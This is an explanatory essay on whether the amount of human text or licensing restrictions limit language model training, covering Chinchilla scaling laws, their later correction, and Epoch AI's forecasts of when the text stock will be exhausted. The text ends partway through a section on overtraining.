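# Whether data volume or data licensing limits language model training

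## What would make data or licensing the binding constraint?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words that people wrote for other purposes, most of them published on the web. For years developers have made better models by training larger ones on more text, but two shortages could end that. Developers could run out of text because people have written only so much, or there could be plenty left that they may not use because its owners refuse permission or ask for payment.

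### A training run

Apertus, a model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, is a convenient example because its makers published the data, code and settings. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the training run in detail.

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, uses a figure of 0.8 English words per token. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters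 slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Apertus went through about 1.1 million of these steps, with 8.4 million tokens in each batch at first and 16.8 million later. In total, it read 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are on average, in units called nats, and lower is better. Small differences in loss matter a good deal. When the Apertus team tested its design on a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.906 to 1.843. This means the geometric average of the probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 15% to about 16%. Even with this small improvement, the new design needed 30 to 40% fewer tokens to match the old one's final loss.

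Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Apertus this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The work took around 6 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic). An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. Developers often run several epochs over the text they value most, and the Apertus team used its best-rated code twice in the last stage.

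### Finite is not the same as binding

An input is the binding constraint if spending a little more on it would improve the model more than spending the same amount on any other input. Identifying the constraint therefore means comparing how much the model would improve if the developer spent its next million dollars on chips, engineers, new text or the right to use existing text.

Under this definition, a resource can be finite without being the binding constraint. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use in training. Apertus was trained on a twentieth of that amount. Its team had planned to stop at 9 trillion tokens but continued to 15 trillion, so a lack of text did not determine the length of the run.

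Training on more text takes more compute. A developer that has already divided a fixed compute budget optimally between model size and tokens would gain almost nothing from 10% more text. To train on all of it within the same budget, the developer would have to shrink the model by about 9%, and the harm from the smaller model would cancel the gain from the extra text. A developer with spare compute and no unused text would lower its loss by training on the same additional text. Whether text is the binding constraint therefore depends on the developer and how much compute it has.

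Using all the available text would not immediately make it the binding constraint, because a developer can keep enlarging the model while the dataset stays the same size. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could deliver gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before it levels off. The shortage would first make progress more expensive and only much later stop it.

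### From all text to permitted text

The supply of text can be pictured as a series of nested sets. The largest is all text ever written, including letters, private messages and unscanned books. Inside it is the text on the public web, then the part of the web that a crawler has copied, then the part of that copy that passes quality filters, and finally the part that a developer has permission to use. Arguments about data volume concern the outer sets, while those about licensing concern the innermost one.

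Most developers outside the largest companies get their crawled text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007. Its crawler, CCBot, visits the web about once a month, and anyone can download the results for free. The October 2026 edition holds 2.16 billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

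Most of a crawl is useless for training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data the Allen Institute for AI kept for its Olmo 3 models from 104 Common Crawl editions running up to the end of 2024.

| Step | Web documents left (billions) | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 | 100% |
| English text only, without spam, fragments and boilerplate | 38.8 | 15% |
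| Exact copies removed | 12.8 | 5% |
| Near copies removed | 9.8 | 4% |
| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 | 4% |
| Chosen for the training mix | 3.15 | 1% |

Much of the 99% of the web that was removed was repeat crawls of the same page, or pages in other languages. The 9.7 billion clean documents that remained contained about 8 trillion tokens, and the team left out some two thirds of those documents. It had compute for about 6 trillion tokens in all, and chose to train on the best pages up to seven times rather than on the mediocre ones once. It also made about four and a half passes over 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, for a total of 152 billion. So this developer had a surplus of ordinary English web text but not of good mathematical text. Lovelace and colleagues expect the same pattern more widely, with the tightest limits in mathematics, code and the smaller languages.

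The amount of available data depends even more on language than on subject. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model for mobile phones, reports that a single Common Crawl edition contained 2.3 billion documents, of which 19.2 million were in German and 1.9 million remained after filtering. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content.

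The picture of nested sets is simplified in two ways. First, permission already affects which pages enter the archive, because CCBot obeys robots.txt, the file that specifies which of a website's pages automated crawlers may fetch. A count that starts from the archive therefore misses pages whose owners have closed them to CCBot. Second, a developer with money can get text from outside the crawl by licensing a publisher's private archive or scanning a printed book.

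### What "permitted" can mean

Claims about how much text licensing takes away often disagree because the people making them have different rules in mind.

The strictest rule admits only openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built on this rule. It contains public domain works, such as US federal documents and books published in the United States before 1929, and works under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This permits Creative Commons licences that require only attribution but excludes those that forbid commercial use or adapted versions. The paper found that only a small fraction of the web qualifies. Because a page may display an open licence that covers only a photograph, the team checked by hand the thousand largest sites that carried a suitable licence mark. The whole collection, including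 code and books, is about 8 terabytes before final filtering, while the filtered English web text for Olmo 3 alone is 36.5 terabytes. Much less openly licensed text is available outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed German collection, which draws on 41 sources and has 154.56 billion tokens, or about 1% of what Apertus was trained on.

A looser rule adds text licensed by contract. The amount this adds varies by developer, because each can use only the licensed text it has paid for. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain*, complain that some of these contracts are exclusive, so one company's licence can reduce the text available to all the others. They write for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for an open web.

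The loosest rule, which Apertus followed, admits everything not opted out. The team collected the robots.txt files of the largest web domains, up to a million in English and a million in other languages, as they stood in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. If the team could find no file, it kept the pages. The filter removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

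One rule therefore removes less than a tenth of the English text, while another removes most of the web. The phrase "permissively licensed" obscures this difference. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, describes the original data as drawn "only from permissively licensed sources". For the web pages, this cannot mean that each author granted a licence. FineWeb, one of the web collections behind Apertus, carries an open licence, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that such a licence covers only the compilation, and each document's author keeps the copyright.

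Some legal systems may not require permission at all. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, compares the European Union's opt-out rule with individual licensing of every work and with unrestricted text mining. Under unrestricted mining, the law excludes no text that developers could otherwise use, so licensing cannot be the binding constraint.

### Access, permission and price

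People call text "unavailable" for training in three different situations. The developer may have no technical means of getting it, as with an unscanned book or a conversation on someone else's messaging service. The text may be easy to download, but its owner forbids training on it. Or the owner may be willing to provide it for a fee.

Robots.txt is a matter of permission. Site owners use it to state what crawlers may access, but it cannot stop them, although its users often speak of "blocking" crawlers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite an estimate by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, that 30% of all web scrapes violate robots.txt. A paywall does more to prevent access, and usually offers it for a price. The Olmo 3 team respected both when it collected 238 million academic documents with its own crawler.

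Money can overcome the technical barrier to using old books. According to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 Chinese business report on AI companies buying up used books, single orders ranged from 1,000 to a million copies, and booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. Private messages are harder to obtain because they combine all the obstacles. Villalobos and colleagues excluded them from their estimate because of legal problems and because the messages are split among rival companies.

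The distinction matters because a price limits some developers more than others. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Ettinger and colleagues put the chip time for their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. The richest companies could treat billions of dollars for text as another expense, but a university could not begin training at that price.

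### What would count as evidence

Lovelace and colleagues state the volume hypothesis as "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck." They mean good text, and they grant that raw text is abundant. They reason that the compute available for training grows faster than the supply of good text, so the largest developers must eventually run short, whatever the law allows. If they are right, developers with ample chips and few legal restrictions should be training on the same text many times, enlarging their models faster than their datasets, and paying people to write or digitise more. New text of ordinary quality should noticeably lower their models' loss, whoever owns it. The hypothesis would be in doubt if repeated text, or text written by models, worked nearly as well as new text.

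Under the licensing hypothesis, enough good text is already technically accessible, but models are held back because its owners withhold it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir add that the most valuable text is the most likely to be withheld, in which case a small loss of tokens could cause a large loss of quality. Researchers can test the hypothesis by training two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one with the withheld text and one without. The difference in performance is the data compliance gap. A wide gap would support the hypothesis, and a gap near zero would count against it, at least for the rule being tested.

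Equal token counts are essential because a model trained only on permitted text may do worse simply from having less training data. In that case, the owners' refusal would have caused the harm, but any other decent text could make up for it, so both hypotheses would be partly right. If the model does worse even with the same number of tokens, the withheld text contained something that the permitted text lacks.

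Spending is a rougher test. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and they expected the proportions to reverse if data became the bottleneck. But total spending on data would not show whether the bottleneck was volume or licensing. Money spent on scanning books or commissioning new writing points to a shortage of text, while money spent on the right to use pages that a crawler copied years ago points to licensing. Low spending is even harder to interpret, because a developer that takes text without asking pays nothing for it, however much its model depends on it.

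## What did the Chinchilla experiments show about data?

With the same amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on a lot. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs, help with this choice by predicting the loss of a large run. The choice also affects how fast training uses up the supply of text. Developers would need little new text if extra compute were best used to train larger models, but a great deal if it were best used to train for longer.

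### The advice to build bigger models

The first influential law favoured size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Loss fell along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grew, and larger models learned more from each token. For a given amount of compute, the lowest loss came from a very large model whose training stopped well before it had learned all it could. As compute C rises, the best model size N and number of training tokens D grow as

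N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. The team also estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. If these figures had held up, few people would have worried about running out of text, because a millionfold increase in compute would require only about 42 times as many tokens.

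Developers built models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and MT-NLG on slightly fewer.

### Four hundred training runs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

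One method was to train models of each size for four different lengths of time and find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and train models of many sizes on each. At each budget, the smallest models had too few parameters to make use of all the text they were trained on, and the largest used up the budget before they had trained on enough. Loss plotted against model size formed a valley, and the team took its lowest point as the best size. The third method was to fit a formula for the loss to all the runs and use it to calculate the best split of compute between model size and data.

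| Estimate | Growth of model size | Growth of tokens | Tokens for a model of 1 trillion parameters | Tokens for a model of 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | – | – |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss along the training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 21 trillion | 216 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed compute budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 27 trillion | 292 trillion |
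| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 94 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

DeepMind's three exponents are close together, and all imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much text. The team got similar exponents when it repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different web dataset and on computer code. Both the training curves and the fixed-budget experiment gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

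The fitted formula gives a much higher text requirement for large models than the other two methods do. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, the requirement is almost five times the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate as the usable stock of public text. The other two estimates are just within that stock. Predictions of when text would run out would therefore have differed greatly depending on which of DeepMind's methods they used.

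Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier study's error to how it handled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and had treated the loss partway through as the loss of a shorter run, although a run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss.

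Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that a larger cause was how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These are a negligible share of a large model but about half of a model with 20 million parameters, and most models in the 2020 study were small. When Pearce and Song took a formula fitted to DeepMind's runs, removed the embeddings and looked only at models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, they got an exponent for model size of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the embeddings and 0.74 without them. Switching from Kaplan's type of learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. *Resolving Discrepancies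 in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reproduces the older law, by copying its batch size and schedule and leaving the model's last layer out of the count. Neither paper supports the older law's conclusion that models should grow faster than data.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested its prediction at a much larger scale. Training Gopher had taken 5.76 × 10²³ operations, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. For that amount of compute, the three methods predicted that the best model would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the upper end, partly because of the dataset it had, and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text.

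Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher. It scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and lower in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied set of language tests, it averaged 65.1%, against 54.4% for Gopher. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a public dataset that covers books, scientific papers, code and court opinions.

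The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of the extra text, because DeepMind had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. Both changes helped in tests on smaller models. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain the test material, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the Pile results than on the exams. They also had only two large models to compare. Still, the optimiser is unlikely to explain Chinchilla's results without the extra text, because Chinchilla also outperformed MT-NLG, which was more than seven times its size.

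### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted divides the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters removes 21% of the size term, and doubling the tokens removes 18% of the data term.

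The best split of a compute budget follows from the approximation C = 6ND. Once a developer has fixed C and chosen N, the number of tokens can only be D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N increases, the size term shrinks and the data term grows. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out, that is, where the derivative with respect to N is zero. This gives the condition

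αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls for each 1% of extra parameters, and the right side how much it falls for each 1% of extra tokens. Both cost 1% more compute, so a developer should move compute from one to the other until the gains are equal. Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. If β is smaller than α, as in the published fit, the best ratio rises as compute grows, which is why very large models need so much more text under the fitted formula.

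### How data came to look like the bottleneck

With the published constants, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so unlimited text would have lowered its loss five times as much as infinite model size. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would still have had a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than the 1.937 the formula gives for Chinchilla. Even Chinchilla's data term, at 0.16, was about twice its size term of 0.08.

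Many readers concluded from these numbers that the field was short of data. The blogger nostalgebraist made the best-known version of the argument in *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022). Nostalgebraist put DeepMind's constants into the formula and concluded that data had replaced model size as the limit on language models. A return to building enormous models, nostalgebraist wrote, would mean that developers had hit a barrier to using more data and were missing out on large gains. Nostalgebraist also described the supply of specialised text such as code as "woefully tiny" next to the possible benefit, and complained that the research literature was too vague to show whether general text was running out. The post's calculations assumed that models never read the same text twice.

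The argument about Gopher was right that DeepMind would have got a better model by training on more text, but a large data term doesn't prove that text is scarce. Chinchilla's tokens came from the same collection as Gopher's, and Chinchilla had trained on only about a fifth of the collection's news articles and an eighth of its code by the end. DeepMind therefore had plenty of text when it trained Gopher. The binding constraint was compute, and DeepMind had put too much of it into parameters.

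Chinchilla seemed to make a stronger case that data volume limits training. DeepMind had chosen the model's size to suit its compute budget, yet in the fitted loss equation, the term for limited data was still twice the term for limited model size. That ratio depended on the equation's fitted constants.

### The replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI checked the fit. They did not have DeepMind's raw results, so they recovered them from a chart in the 2022 paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five outliers with very few tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

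The published constants fit these runs poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported an implausibly narrow range for the model size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that establishing a range that narrow would take around 600,000 training runs. The formula also implied a best ratio of around 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods pointed to 20, the ratio the company used to train Chinchilla.

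There were two mistakes. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors of the runs where it should have added them up, and this caused the fitting software to stop before it reached the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication. That sounds harmless, but β is an exponent on a number in the billions, and the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The new fit is

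L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table gives the terms for both models under each set of constants.

| Constants | Model | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Published in 2022 | Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 2022 fit before rounding | Gopher | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| 2022 fit before rounding | Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
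| Besiroglu and colleagues | Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Under the new fit, Gopher still needed more text, while Chinchilla's size and data terms are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each. The size terms have hardly changed. Most of the loss that the old fit counted as due to a lack of data is now included in E, the part that no amount of text can remove, which rose from 1.69 to 1.82.

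This weakens the case for a data bottleneck considerably. Unlimited text would improve Chinchilla by 0.075, less than half of what the published constants promised, and unlimited parameters would improve it by slightly more. The comparison with an infinitely large model also turns around. On Gopher's 300 billion tokens, such a model would now reach a loss of 1.949 and beat Chinchilla. According to the new constants, 2.2 trillion parameters would be enough to match it, at about seven times Chinchilla's compute. That is a very inefficient way to make up for missing text, but the old formula had ruled it out altogether. (Nobody should trust the exact figure. It lies far outside the range of the experiments, and the formula did worst on just the kind of run that combines many parameters with few tokens.)

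The forecasts for larger models change even more. For Gopher's compute, the unrounded 2022 constants give an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The new constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the figures for the model DeepMind built. For the 10-trillion-parameter model, the new constants give about 144 trillion tokens, a tenth of the earlier figure and less than half of the estimated stock. On Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list nostalgebraist's post and some of Epoch's own work among the analyses that relied on the faulty values.

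The new constants have wide margins of error. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B's value. The errors in B and β partly cancel, because a larger B with a larger β gives a similar curve over the range of the experiments, but they matter more when the curve is extrapolated far beyond that range. The standard error of E is only 0.03, so the higher floor is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

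The size and data terms are nearly equal because, as derived above, α times the size term equals β times the data term in any compute-optimal model, and α and β are nearly the same. This calculation will therefore never show a compute-optimal model to be short of data, however little text is left in the world. Evidence for a coming shortage has to come from the growth rates, which still hold after the correction. If tokens should grow with the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, compared with 3.5 times under Kaplan's exponent.

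### How many tokens per parameter?

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested both the ratio of 20 and the claim that it stays constant. They found that the model sizes listed in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15% from those a standard formula gives for the same designs. They refitted the law with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 each time. They also distorted the sizes on purpose. Multiplying them all by the same number left the ratio constant across compute budgets, but adding a fixed number to each, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made it rise or fall with compute. DeepMind's result is therefore unlikely to come from errors in the listed sizes. Since the study reuses DeepMind's runs, it cannot show whether other developers would find the same ratio.

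Later experiments have found different best ratios of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two filtered web datasets. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a ratio of about 25 for fresh text from Common Crawl, with models of up to 361 million parameters. For a fixed amount of compute, a higher ratio also means a smaller model, so the need for text grows more slowly than the ratio. With the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Apertus, the best number of tokens would be 3.2 trillion at a ratio of 10 and 5.1 trillion at a ratio of 25.

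Data quality is one possible reason for the spread. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek which found that better data lowers the best ratio. The low figure of 10 to 12 on carefully filtered web pages seems to fit, but the study that reported it found no clear difference in the ratio between several ways of selecting pages, some much stricter than others. Filtering may matter less than other differences between the experiments. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models (2026)*, which uses 20 as its reference point, notes that DeepMind used a different model family, optimiser, tokenizer and mix of data.

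The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compares tokenizers that pack different amounts of text into each token. The best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant across them, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls as each token holds more text. If a new tokenizer fits 25% more text into each token, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter becomes 16 for the same text.

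Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their ratio of tokens to parameters depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. Developers also seldom choose the best ratio for training. Many train far longer to get a small model that is cheap to run, and *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) finds a median of 210 tokens per parameter among conventional models with 10 to 100 billion parameters.

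A more basic objection concerns the shape of the formula. Because it simply adds the size term to the data term, an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 134 training runs of their own and 404 from an earlier study known as Farseer. They found that raising size and data together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. Text is worth more to a larger model. They proposed a version with one additional constant, k:

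L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On most of their data, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. When they used their smaller runs to predict their largest ones, the average error was 5.2% with the old formula and 0.7% with the new one. The old formula was accurate in the middle of the range but inaccurate at the extremes, where a model had far too much or far too little text for its size, as a developer's model would in a real shortage.

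The two formulas also differ on how much text to use. For the Farseer runs, their best ratios of text to model size differ by a factor of about ten once compute reaches ten times the amount used in the experiments. The best ratio falls as compute grows in those runs, so a hundredfold increase in compute would call for about seven times as much text. In Videau and colleagues' own runs, the ratio rises, and the same increase would call for about twelve times as much text. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen hints that the largest budgets might favour even smaller models and more text. Ten times the text for a hundred times the compute is a reasonable middle estimate, but nobody has shown that it holds for the largest models.

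The new formula also casts doubt on the size of the data term. In the Meta runs, it lowers E from 1.75 to 1.14, which means that better models and more data could remove much more of the loss. Videau and colleagues do not claim that the true floor is this low. None of the runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off, so the measurements determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. The same doubt applies to Chinchilla's equal terms of 0.08, but less strongly, because the new formula stays close to the old one on DeepMind's original measurements.

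### What the law assumes about text

Lovelace and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla law treats every training token as new. This was nearly true in DeepMind's experiments, where runs covered less than one full pass over the whole collection, although Chinchilla trained on the small Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. But when a model trains on everything once, more text also means more training steps, and the experiments never varied one without the other. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their data term covers both the limited sample of text and the limited number of steps. A high data term therefore cannot show whether a model needed new text or just more training, which could have come from repeating the old text.

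The law also treats all tokens as equally useful. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) objects that two datasets of the same length can differ in repetition, variety and noise. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves expected larger datasets to help only if the text was good. The constants A, B and E reflect the average quality of the text the researchers used, so they can't be used to calculate the value of a particular book or website, or to predict what would happen if a developer had to replace good text with worse.

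The formula also has no term for who owns the text. The opt-out filter for Apertus removed about 8% of the English tokens. If Chinchilla had been trained on 8% fewer tokens, the refitted formula predicts that its loss would have been about 0.002 nats higher, a negligible amount. The prediction is the same whether the missing pages are near-copies of pages that remain or the only good sources on their subject.

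## How much human text exists, and how fast is training using it up?

If the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, developers will eventually run short of text. When that happens depends on how much text exists and how fast datasets are growing. Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of both in 2022 and revised it in 2024. In the revision, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the largest training runs would most likely use the entire stock of usable public text by 2028.

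### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the team started from the pages in Google's index. Google doesn't publish the size of this index, but it does report the number of results for any search word. If a word appears on 1% of pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team repeated this calculation with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

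Common Crawl supplied the length of a page. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the layout code is gone, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The stock is then

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion, presumably because the team simulated the full range of each input instead of multiplying the middle values. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages. The team used Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words, so using the search page would have roughly halved the estimate.

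| Stock | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 | 75 billion distinct addresses |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 | Google result counts |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 | Number of internet users |

The team based its estimate for the whole web on the number of users rather than the number of pages. From the activity that large platforms report, it estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. It then assumed that the average user had written the same amount in every earlier year, and added up the yearly totals. This figure is much less certain than the other two. As a cross-check on the closed platforms, the team divided the text on a few well-known sites by each site's share of web traffic. This gave a total of 3,000 trillion tokens based on Facebook and 140 trillion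 based on Reddit.

### From raw text to usable text

The forecast uses the indexed web with two corrections, one of which is for quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without harming the model much. In one of the experiments behind this range, a model did best when trained on the highest-quality tenth of a raw crawl, and using the rest was no better than repeating that tenth.

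The other correction is for repetition, since a model still learns something when it trains on the same text again. The experiments the team relied on suggested that repetition could increase the effective size of a dataset by a factor of 3 to 15. The team capped the factor at 5 because higher values would require far more passes over the data than developers normally make.

A rough calculation reproduces the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion different tokens, and training on them more than once makes them worth about three times as many. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the effective stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus are about a seventh of the 100 trillion different tokens.

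The Olmo 3 team got 8 trillion tokens of clean English text from Common Crawl, which provides a check on the quality correction. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. If the other languages yielded as much per page, the whole archive would hold about 18 trillion clean tokens, or 14% of the 130 trillion in the table. That share is near the bottom of the 10% to 40% range. At 14%, the indexed web would hold about 70 trillion different tokens instead of 100 trillion.

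Neither correction accounts for permission to use the text. The estimate includes copyrighted articles. It also includes pages whose owners have told AI crawlers to stay away, because a site can refuse those crawlers and remain in Google's index. The stock of permitted text must therefore be smaller, but this model gives no way to estimate by how much.

### When demand meets supply

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future datasets in two ways, the simpler of which was to extend the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

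The other projection starts from compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 410 trillion tokens (the square root of 20C/6, which is 1.67 × 10²⁹) for a model with 20 trillion parameters. Demand meets supply at this point in the forecast, because the team expected the stock to have grown to around 400 trillion tokens by then.

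Epoch AI gave the two projections equal weight. Its median date for a training run that uses the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The interval is surprisingly narrow, given how little anyone knows about the stock, because demand grows so fast. When datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times as large lasts only about 2.6 years longer. The team also worried that Common Crawl might contain too much English, which could make the true web 2.25 times as large as estimated, but this would delay the date by less than a year.

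Developers would run short of new text before the crossing date, because the effective stock includes repeated training on the same text. A dataset that started at 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and grew at the historical rate would pass 100 trillion in early 2027, after which the developer would have to repeat ordinary web text as well as its preferred sources.

### Why developers overtrain

The 2028 date assumes that models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers use more, which is called overtraining, to get a small model that is cheap to run. Overtraining wastes some training compute but can save more compute when the model is used.

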